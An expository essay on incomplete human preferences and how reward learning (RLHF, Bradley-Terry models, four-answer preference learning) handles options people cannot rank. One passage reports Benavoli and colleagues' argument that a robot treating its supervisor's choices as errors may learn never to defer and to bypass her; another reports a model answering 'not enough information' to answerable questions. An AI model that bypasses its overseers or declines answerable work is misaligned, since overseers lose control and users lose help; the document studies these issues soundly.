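In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney tested three explanations of why people mix options: random variation in their choices, a taste for hedging, and incomplete preferences. Random variation accounted for most of the mixing and incomplete preferences for only a small part. This is hard to reconcile with the 30 percent that Halevy and colleagues found. The questions may explain the difference, since Adeney studied attitudes to risk while the Toronto students were unsure of a fact.

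People may also become more consistent with practice. In the headset experiments, the odds that someone in the forced group made an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 percent with each new menu, although participants learned nothing new about the headsets. Leaving out everyone's first five choices narrowed the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) reports a direct test of learning, in which people chose from the same 15 menus of lotteries repeatedly, without feedback. The test examines whether people learn to choose as if they had a strict ranking, or whether a ranking with ties fits their choices throughout.

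If a ranking with ties fits someone's choices from the start, she may have had that ranking all along. But someone who becomes consistent only with practice may be learning what she wanted, or she may be building a ranking as she goes. If she is building one, her later choices don't show that she *already* weighed the options on one scale when she began.

Forcing a choice may also have little effect on average exchange rates. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* compares the weights donors gave to features such as travel time and public recognition, estimated once from forced choices and once from choices with an opt-out. The two sets of weights did not differ significantly. This result is reassuring for a blood service that wants to predict how donors in general will respond, but it is weaker evidence about individuals, since some donors may have had no settled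 exchange rate even if the average stayed the same.

### From headsets to patients

These experiments used headsets and small gambles, and their results may not apply to choices about lives and friendships. People might find it harder to rank things that differ more deeply, as Nielsen and Rigotti's participants did with gambles that were far apart. They might also think more carefully when more is at stake, and resolve conflicts that they would leave unresolved in a laboratory. Because many people disapprove of trading lives for money, a refusal to answer may express a moral objection rather than an inability to rank.

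*Who should receive treatment?* comes closer to the choices that matter, because it asked people to set priorities between groups of patients, such as children and the elderly. In each of four scenarios, only 42 to 51 percent of respondents were willing to trade one group's treatment against the other's. In the scenario with children and the elderly, 94 percent of those willing to trade favoured the children. Those unwilling to trade may have been unable to rank the groups, but they may also have thought that all patients had an equal claim, or objected to the question.

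Surveys could separate these reasons by offering different ways to decline. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* describes an Australian study of health gains for children and adults, which will test what happens when respondents do not have to prefer one group. But their only alternative is to call the two groups equivalent, so someone who cannot rank them would have to misrepresent her view by either reporting a tie or picking a group.

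Incomplete preferences also make it harder to find out who is worst off. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that a well-being measure based on such preferences gives each person a range instead of a single score. If one person's well-being lies between 40 and 60 and another's between 50 and 55, either could be the worse off, and a government that wants to help the worst off first must make its own value judgement to decide between them.

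## What a reward fitted to forced choices tells a learner

Machines that learn from human choices are usually trained only on forced ones. To train a chatbot, for example, engineers have a language model write two answers to the same question and ask a person, called an annotator, which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single number, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Engineers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

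### From paired comparisons to an exchange rate

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, it makes the chance that someone picks A over B depend only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the rewards are equal, the chance that A is chosen is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A's reward is one unit higher and 88 percent if it is two units higher. For two options, this is the same rule as the conditional logit that McFadden fitted to freeway route choices in California.

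An analyst can get an exchange rate as McFadden did, by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as lives saved and money spent, and dividing one fitted weight by another. If each life saved adds 2 to the reward and each million dollars spent subtracts 0.25, saving one life makes up for spending $8 million (2 / 0.25).

The formula assumes that every option has a number on one scale. Fitting it estimates those numbers, and it will produce estimates for any set of answers. Even if an annotator tossed a coin every time, the analyst would get two weights, both close to zero, and their ratio could be almost anything. A fitted rate is therefore no evidence that people have a single scale. A bad fit can be evidence against one, and Raheja and Pochhi note that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce except as error.

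### A rate that nobody has

A fitted rate can mislead, as it does for the agency with two rates, $4 million and $15 million per life. Suppose the agency tosses a coin whenever a programme's cost falls between the two. A reward learner is trained on many of its decisions about programmes that each save one life, at costs spread evenly from $0 to $19 million. The best-fitting weights are about 2.59 for a life and 0.272 for each million dollars, which gives a rate of about $9.5 million per life.

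| Cost per life | How often the agency accepts | How often the fitted model expects it to |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 100% | 89% |
| $5 million | 50% | 77% |
| $12 million | 50% | 34% |
| $17 million | 0% | 11% |

The fitted model describes an agency that has one rate and often makes mistakes. It predicts that the agency will turn down one in nine programmes at $2 million, but the agency never does. It also predicts that the agency will strongly prefer a $5 million programme to a $12 million one, but the agency accepts both equally often.

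The reported rate also depends on which programmes the learner saw. If the costs had run only from $0 to $10 million, the best fit would have been about $7.7 million, even though the agency's values would have been the same. For an agency that had one rate and made the kind of errors the formula assumes, both sets of programmes would give roughly the same figure.

An engineer who noticed the bad fit still could not tell what caused it. Suppose the decisions came from a large population in which half the people have a firm rate of $4 million and the other half a firm rate of $15 million. Everyone accepts programmes below $4 million, half accept those in between, and nobody accepts those above $15 million. The pooled data and the fitted rate of $9.5 million are the same as before, but nobody is undecided and nobody's rate is close to $9.5 million. Raheja and Pochhi report a more general result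 by Qin and colleagues: when annotators differ, an engineer cannot learn the mix of their preferences from paired comparisons alone, and would need them to rank three or more answers.

In this example, a simpler remedy is to record who made each choice and ask the same people again. Lowering the cost slightly also helps:

| Who is choosing | The same $8 million programme, offered repeatedly | The cost falls to $7 million |
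|---|---|---|
| One person with a noisy rate of $9.5 million | Accepts about 60% of the time | Accepts about 66% of the time |
| One person with two rates | Accepts half the time | Still accepts half the time |
| People with firm rates of $4 million or $15 million | Each always accepts or always rejects | Nobody changes their answer |

These differences matter once the learner acts. At a rate of $9.5 million, it would fund a programme that costs $9 million per life and refuse one that costs $10 million. The undecided agency would object to neither decision. In the divided population, half the people would firmly oppose the first decision and the other half the second.

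### Annotators without a preference

Annotators may also answer without having any view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in RLHF, especially for the questions about values that matter most to AI alignment. They draw on a 1964 study of public opinion, in which Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, seemed to vary at random.

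Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types. Some express a genuine preference. Some express a preference that the annotator put together on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. Others reflect no preference, as when someone has to rate a routine greeting. The rest result from a faulty question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, their disagreement is little evidence about their values. To tell these types apart, they recommend repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. They add that these checks will miss an annotator who consistently misunderstands the question.

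They also measured the effect of inconsistent annotators in two existing datasets. Excluding the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are large and a good reason to test annotators for consistency. They don't show that the remaining annotators were right, because people who answer inconsistently may also hold different views from everyone else.

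Dropping inconsistent people can also discard good evidence. The agency with two rates gives varying answers about an $8 million programme, but its answers about programmes at $2 million or $17 million are reliable. A learner should keep those answers and treat only the middle range as unsettled. Everyone in the divided population would pass every test of consistency, yet the pooled rate would still be wrong for all of them.

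Ghafouri and colleagues concede that variable answers can be informative. If an annotator picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, it may be fair to treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object that the usual models don't distinguish an annotator with a weak preference from one who has no preference or one who responds to the order of the answers.

### Preferences and mistakes

Even a perfect record of behaviour would not show whether someone who accepts a programme half the time is free to choose either way, or has a firm rate for trading one value against another and keeps making mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

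They imagine a learner that already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so that watching her for longer would add nothing. The learner tries to explain her behaviour by combining a reward, which represents what she wants, with what they call a planner, which represents how she turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward whatever, some planner connects the two. Applied to the agency, their argument allows all of these explanations:

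- It has a rate of $9.5 million per life and makes random errors.
- It wants nothing, and simply follows a procedure.
- It wants to make exactly the decisions it makes, each for its own sake.
- It wants to waste money and lose lives, and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner cannot solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. An analyst can build them directly from a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of human biases is long and complicated. Reversing both the wants and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. A learner that picked the wrong explanation could do great harm while scoring its actions as helpful.

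The learner therefore needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, such as that people usually prefer more lives saved to fewer. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative and point out that people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Asking someone which of her choices were mistakes helps only if the learner assumes that she knows and answers honestly.

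Later work has got useful results from such assumptions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) separates a person's goals from her mistaken beliefs. In its example, a robot moves around a grid towards a treasure. A woman wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a path that heads left. A learner that assumes she understands the grid will infer that she likes the left side. Marklund and Van Roy's learner scores each path by the reward collected along it plus her estimate of the reward that will follow. It can then infer that she wants the treasure and has misjudged the route.

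This is progress on one kind of error, but it does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who never denied that assumptions help. One of Marklund and Van Roy's axioms is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences. This assumes that she ranks all the options, so their method cannot reveal that she leaves some unranked.

Assumptions about errors can still help detect indecision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a rule like Bradley-Terry with "lapses", in which the chooser sometimes picks at random whatever the options are. If the agency's coin tosses were lapses, they would be as common at $2 million as at $8 million, but its choice at $2 million never varies. An analyst who accepts this account of errors has good evidence that the agency is undecided. An analyst who thinks errors become more common when a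 choice is close can still say that the agency has a single rate.

### Whether a machine needs a single number

Engineers have a good answer to much of this. A machine has to act even if the people it serves have not settled their values. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, speed and energy use. It trades one for another whenever it changes speed. A designer who refuses to choose weights does not avoid these trades, just as an agency does not avoid them by refusing to state a price.

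The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, goes further. It holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the machine receives over time. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. Once a goal is expressed as a preference between possible histories, or between gambles on them, a reward can represent it if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

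1. **Completeness.** Of any two options, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** Preferences never run in a circle.
3. **Independence.** If A is preferred to B, a gamble between A and C is preferred to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
4. **Continuity.** If A is preferred to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal indifference.** Adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on that event and lies between 0 and 1.

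The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for utility. The fifth guarantees that the machine can calculate each reward from its latest experience alone.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a reward can express a goal only if the options are comparable and the values behind them are commensurable. This is right, but the paper traces both restrictions to the completeness axiom, which rules out only incomparable options. A worker who gives safety strict priority over pay has complete preferences, but they violate the continuity axiom, because no gamble that includes a more dangerous job is exactly as good to her as a safe job with lower pay.

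A common engineering goal breaks the same axiom. Suppose the taxi's designer wants the fastest service that keeps the expected risk of an accident within a limit. Driving fast exactly meets the limit, driving slowly is well within it, and driving recklessly exceeds it, so the designer prefers fast to slow and slow to reckless. Now consider a gamble between driving fast and driving recklessly. Any chance of driving recklessly takes the expected risk over the limit and makes the gamble worse than driving slowly. With no such chance, the taxi drives fast for certain, which is better than driving slowly. No odds make the gamble exactly as good as driving slowly, as the axiom requires. Engineers can build a taxi with this goal, but no single reward represents it.

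So a designer does not have to use a single reward just because the taxi must act. The taxi could follow a limit, keep several scores, or choose freely among routes when its scores disagree. An observer could calculate exchange rates from whatever it did, but this repeats the argument from choice with a machine in place of the worker.

The defence works much better for a reward that a designer sets. Choosing weights for a taxi is like choosing the value of a statistical life that a government department will use. But if we use a learner to fit weights to passengers' choices and report them as the passengers' values, we are making a claim about what people already think. Bowling and colleagues' theorem does not support that claim, because it covers only preferences that satisfy the axioms and does not show that anyone's do.

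### Exchange rates for language models

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and fitted the answers with a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average.

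To calculate exchange rates, they asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

By this method, the answers of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about 10 American lives.

The answers are impressively consistent. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, and rankings changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages or added typing errors. Few human participants in the experiments with lotteries or headsets were as consistent. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from activity inside the models. These results are good evidence that something in the models orders the outcomes.

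It is much weaker evidence for a rate of ten to one, because a high rate may reflect a strong preference between countries or just a weak response to the number of lives. Under a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If a model's answers depend only slightly on the number of lives, *a* is small, and even a small difference between countries implies a large exchange rate. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries and *b* differs by 0.46. The implied rate is exp(0.46 / 0.2), or about 10. If *a* were 1, the same difference would imply a rate of about 1.6.

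The method also cannot distinguish a missing preference from indifference. Models sometimes pick "A" whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose express indifference this way, and count such answers as 50–50. Counting them this way made the fitted utilities predict other answers better, which supports the view that the models have no strong preference in these cases. But a model that could not rank two outcomes might answer the same way. Mazeika and colleagues also treat more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, although someone indifferent between many options can have complete preferences.

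*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o's preferences between countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its responses again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. The critics conclude that the forced question largely creates the hierarchy. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, noting that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Its developer may well have trained it to do so, much as people condemn trading lives for money whatever they would do themselves. Varying the numbers would be a better test. If a model still answered "No preference" between one life in one country and ten in another, it could not be valuing each life equally. It would be either refusing to compare them or failing to rank them.

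Many other models choose a neutral option when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends, and between 48.2 and 100 percent of their stated answers were neutral. The paper left these answers out when it ranked values, much as economists leave out people who refuse to put a price on nature. The resulting ranking may be clear, but it covers only the cases in which the model chose a side.

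A comment on the forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika saying that exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. If so, the original rates describe answers given without reasoning first, and may be a poor guide to what a model would do after reasoning about a decision that affects people's lives.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, checked whether fitted utilities predict anything besides more choices. The rankings they fitted for seven models correctly predicted 94 percent of choices held back from the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat texts written for a low-ranked one only 51.2 percent of the time, which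 is about chance. The models could do better, since urging them to try hard produced the winning text 76.8 percent of the time. The promised outcome also had some effect, since their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. A ranking can therefore fit a model's choices very well even if the outcomes ranked highly don't act as incentives when the model writes.

Exchange rates look more solid in a narrower setting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. They fitted this utility, where β measures dislike of risk:

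utility = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

β is the ratio of two fitted weights, so it is an exchange rate between return and risk. It ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. A model at the low end would favour an investment that returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30 percent over one that returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, while a model at the high end would favour the safer one.

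Buchanan and Foster could directly read the scores behind the answers of the seven models with public weights. A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities by the same formula as McFadden's. But it does this for any question, even a meaningless one, so having scores is not evidence of a preference. Better evidence is that the choices rarely formed circles and that one simple formula fitted most of them well.

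The models nearly always passed Buchanan and Foster's test of completeness, but the test only measures how reliably a model answers "A" or "B", so a model that answered that it could not rank the investments would fail. The models did worse on other tests. When both options were the same investment, GPT-4o chose the same label about 99 percent of the time. Adding a third option worse than both others often changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two, but rarely changed which one it favoured. A ranking of these investments is therefore easier to defend than any measure of how much better one is than another.

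A language model can also act as the learner and estimate someone else's exchange rates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a short statement of what a person wanted and asked them in several ways about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If one flight is worth $300 to that person and another $250, a model's estimates of the difference should average $50. The models' estimates did not fit any single set of dollar values. The paper points out that even consistent estimates could have been wrong about the person.

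## Reward learning that records when options cannot be ranked

A learner trained on the decisions of the agency with two rates produced a single rate of $9.5 million per life, which the agency did not have. The learner could have done better if the officials had been able to say that they could not rank an $8 million programme against doing nothing. Several researchers now propose collecting such answers and learning from them.

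### The case against forcing an answer

A reward that gives each outcome one number cannot record that a person has not ranked two options. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. Tan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how they want to weigh price against quality. They worry more about systems with a wider influence on people's lives. If such a system scores one career above another, it may steer people towards that career before they have formed their own preference.

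Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add an argument about human control. They imagine a robot that can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a supervisor, who can approve the plan or switch the robot off. The supervisor judges plans by two utility functions. When she must choose between plans she cannot rank, she combines the two functions using a weight that varies slightly from choice to choice.

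Suppose the weight on her first utility averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Plan X beats plan Y by 3 on that utility but loses by 2 on the other. She picks X whenever the weight is above 0.4, or about 84 percent of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she gets this choice wrong 16 percent of the time. If X were better on both utilities, she would always pick it.

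Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a person is never a robot's best option if the robot has one exact estimate of her utility and treats her choices as prone to error. According to the robot's model, she could only replace a good decision with a mistake. Forcing her to choose may therefore teach the robot to bypass her, even though she has made no mistakes.

This result depends on the robot's certainty. A robot that was unsure of her utility would sometimes defer to her even if her choices looked erratic, so building less certain robots is part of the remedy, whatever answers people may give. But a learner that assumes a single rate becomes more confident in that rate as forced choices accumulate. After enough decisions by the agency with two rates, it would be almost certain that the rate was $9.5 million.

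Benavoli and colleagues would let people keep both options. In their simulation, a person with two hidden utilities kept one option if it scored higher on both utilities, and kept both options if each scored higher on one. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the learning algorithm recovered the shape of both utilities. But someone with a single utility may also keep both options if the difference between them is too small to notice, so a record of what she kept would not show whether she had one utility or two.

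### Four possible answers

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people say that they prefer the first option, prefer the second, are indifferent, or find the two incomparable. Engineers usually discard pairs that a person could not compare, treating them as errors. Drago and colleagues use these pairs as evidence that the person's objectives conflict.

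Their learner gives each option a separate reward for each objective, such as the safety and the speed of a self-driving taxi's route. Let d₁ be the first route's advantage in safety and d₂ its advantage in speed, with a negative number if it is worse. Each answer then gets a score:

- **First preferred:** (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- **Second preferred:** −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- **Indifferent:** α
- **Incomparable:** γ × |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β

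A person with a high α readily reports ties, and a person with a high β readily answers "incomparable" whatever the options are. The conflict sensitivity, γ, sets how much a clash between objectives increases the chance of that answer. With more than two objectives, the scores for a preference use the sum of all the differences, and the score for "incomparable" uses the spread of those differences around their average.

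The formula McFadden used for freeway routes turns these scores into probabilities. With one objective and only the two preference answers, it becomes the Bradley-Terry formula.

If γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0, and the first route is better by 3 on safety and worse by 3 on speed, the two preference answers each score 0, "indifferent" scores 0.5, and "incomparable" scores 0.5 × 6/√2, or about 2.12. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 8.34, which sum to 11.99, so the chance of "incomparable" is 8.34/11.99, or about 0.70. If the first route is instead better by 3 on both objectives, the chance of "first preferred" is about 0.88.

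| First route's advantage (safety, speed) | First preferred | Second preferred | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −3 | 8% | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| +3, +3 | 88% | under 1% | 7% | 4% |
| 0, 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| +2, +2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| +5, −1 | 42% | 1% | 9% | 48% |

The formula also gives sensible results under the small-improvement test. If two routes are equal on both objectives and the first improves by 2 on each, "first preferred" becomes by far the most likely answer. If the first route starts 3 ahead on safety and 3 behind on speed, "incomparable" remains slightly more likely than any other answer after the same improvement.

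This model can describe the agency with two rates. Suppose saving a life adds 7.75 to the score on one objective, and each million dollars spent subtracts 1 from the score on the other. With a conflict sensitivity of about 0.23 and the same α and β, "incomparable" is the most likely answer for programmes that cost between about $4 million and $15 million per life. At $8 million, the probability of that answer is 77 percent. The model most often ranks cheaper programmes above doing nothing and more expensive ones below it.

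The formula still contains a kind of common scale, because the odds of "first preferred" against "second preferred" depend only on the total, d₁ + d₂. If the model fitted someone's answers well, we would know that she answers "incomparable" mostly when her objectives conflict, but not whether she adds them up in her head.

### What the extra answers cost

Engineers train a learner by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it fits the data. They prefer a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, because a computer that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can have a convex loss if it meets three modest conditions:

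- When one option is far better on every objective, the likeliest answer is that the person prefers it.
- When the options are equal on every objective, the likeliest answer is "indifferent".
- When each option is far better on some objective, by equal margins, the likeliest answer is "incomparable".

We can see why by gradually changing a route from much safer but much slower than its rival to much faster but much more dangerous. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both ends, and "indifferent" must be the most likely in the middle, where the routes are equal. But a convex loss would force the chance of "incomparable" to stay constant throughout. Drago and colleagues show that the other chances would then also stay constant, so "indifferent" could never become the most likely answer.

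A learner may therefore settle in a dip that is not the lowest point. Part of Drago and colleagues' upper bound on the resulting error shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part remains and is larger the more often people answer "incomparable". The guarantee is therefore weaker for people who often cannot rank their options. They found a way to reach the lowest point for two objectives, but the problem remains open for three.

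Engineers must also know the number of objectives in advance, which is reasonable for a taxi but much less so for someone choosing between careers in law and music. With two objectives, engineers cannot tell from the answers which is safety and which is speed. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives can produce exactly the same answers. With more than three, as there surely are in a career choice, the method offers no useful guarantee about the individual objectives.

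Finally, there is usually no longer a single best behaviour. The learner can find *undominated* behaviours, but somebody still has to choose among them. A behaviour is undominated if no other behaviour does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

### Whether a list of undominated options is enough

The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues that such lists leave two problems unsolved. The first, which he calls the Identification Problem, is that AI agents built to optimise cannot tell incomparable options from equal ones. (Wang uses "incommensurable" for what this report calls "incomparable".) The second, the Resolution Problem, is that even an agent that recognised a hard choice could only pick arbitrarily, whereas people can sometimes deliberate until they have a preference.

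One of his examples is the allocation of donated livers. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organs at risk. According to Wang, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies, including one that ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They recorded each policy's effects on deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They then identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

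Suppose, with invented figures, that there are four policies:

| Policy | Deaths per year | Gap in access between regions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 points |
| B | 1,020 | 6 points |
| C | 1,030 | 8 points |
| D | 1,400 | 5.9 points |

A list of undominated policies leaves out C, because B is better on both counts. It keeps D, although hardly anyone would accept 380 more deaths than under B to narrow the gap by a tenth of a point. It also keeps both A and B, whether officials prefer one of them, are indifferent or cannot rank them. An analyst could try the small-improvement test by cutting the deaths under A to 999, but A and B would both stay on the list. Only the officials' answers could show whether the improvement had led them to prefer A.

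So Wang is right that listing undominated options solves neither problem. The list is still useful because it removes C and shows officials what they would give up by choosing A or B. Once they adopt a policy, a computer can easily rank patients, but only because the officials have already decided how much distance should count.

The four-answer method identifies hard choices better, because people themselves say whether they are indifferent or cannot rank the options. It can also rank some undominated options. With a conflict sensitivity of 0.5, a preference becomes more likely than "incomparable" once an option's advantage on one objective is about six times its disadvantage on the other, so a learner could rank B above D. Wang's claim that all current AI agents fail to identify hard choices is fair for agents trained on forced choices, but it need not apply to a learner like this.

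Wang suggests a different solution, which he has not tested, in which an agent has several reward functions that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If all of them rank one option higher, the agent prefers it, and if their rankings differ, the choice is hard. For example, one function might count a point of the access gap as equal to 3 deaths, and another as equal to 8. Moving from A to B adds 5 deaths for each point it takes off the gap, so the two functions rank A and B differently, and they still do if A has one fewer death. Both rank B far above D. This is close to the sets of utility functions that Dubra and colleagues use, and somebody still has to decide which weightings to include.

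### What people mean by "incomparable"

An annotator paid per comparison earns as much for clicking "incomparable" after a second as for thinking for a minute. The offset β can correct for a constant tendency to do this, but only up to a point, because the method meets its conditions only if β is zero or less. It cannot correct for a tendency to give up whenever a choice takes effort, because objectives often conflict in those choices. A simple check is to mix in pairs where one option is better on every objective. An annotator who calls many of these incomparable is probably not trying. A small fee for declining, like the one in the headset experiments, would also discourage people from clicking "incomparable" to save effort, but it might push those who cannot rank the options to invent a preference.

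Language models that stand in for people also have trouble with this answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three other models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking did not settle the question, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if that was the only item in its bundle and the other bundle had 20. They rarely mentioned making an assumption. In another task, adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that answer even for answerable questions.

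Wang doubts that ordinary people could use an "incomparable" label reliably, because they would have to distinguish it from both indifference and uncertainty. He adds that experts might manage this but would not represent the public. He seems too pessimistic about indifference, because Nielsen and Rigotti's participants rarely confused it with not knowing.

Uncertainty is the harder problem. Drago and colleagues model only conflict between objectives, but acknowledge that people may also fail to compare options because they lack information. A learner that mistook the Toronto students' hesitation over the rectangles for conflict would wrongly infer that their values clashed. Where possible, the learner should supply the missing fact and ask again. If the person then states a preference, she had lacked information. If she still cannot rank the options, a conflict of values is more likely.

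### Acting without a ranking

The taxi has to take some route even if its passenger cannot rank them. What it should do depends on why she cannot:

| Why her answers give no clear ranking | What the learner should do |
|---|---|
| She has one scale but makes errors | Ask again, and act on the best estimate |
| She lacks a fact (Regan) | Ask her, or find out the fact |
| The options are on a par (Chang) | Defer to her, so that she can commit herself |
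| She has good reasons for either (Raz, Sen) | Pick either, at random if necessary |
| The comparison is vague (Broome) | Keep to what she chose before |

Wang reports that Chang thinks a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. This suits the liver policies, since officials have time to deliberate and owe patients an explanation. But Wang points out that for a car in traffic, handing every hard choice to the driver would be dangerous.

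Picking at random is quick and easy, and it is acceptable for choosing between two routes. Wang would accept it for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. Repeated random picks could also lead a learner to swap its way to something worse than what it started with, unless it refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

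Keeping to past practice avoids such drift. In Benavoli and colleagues' model with several utilities, the supervisor keeps the existing plan unless the new one is better, which protects her from changes she has no reason to want. But if policies A and B are unranked, a country following this rule will keep whichever it started with. A patient who would have received a liver under the other policy could fairly ask for a better reason than which policy came first.

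Wang also considers letting AI agents resolve hard choices by revising their own objectives. He writes that no known technology does this the way people reconsider their aims, and that an agent that could do it might adopt objectives its users reject. But a learner that acts for someone else does not need its own preference. If a woman cannot rank law and music, an adviser that formed a preference for her and acted on it would be doing what Tan and colleagues warn against. The adviser would serve her better by describing both careers accurately and leaving the decision to her.
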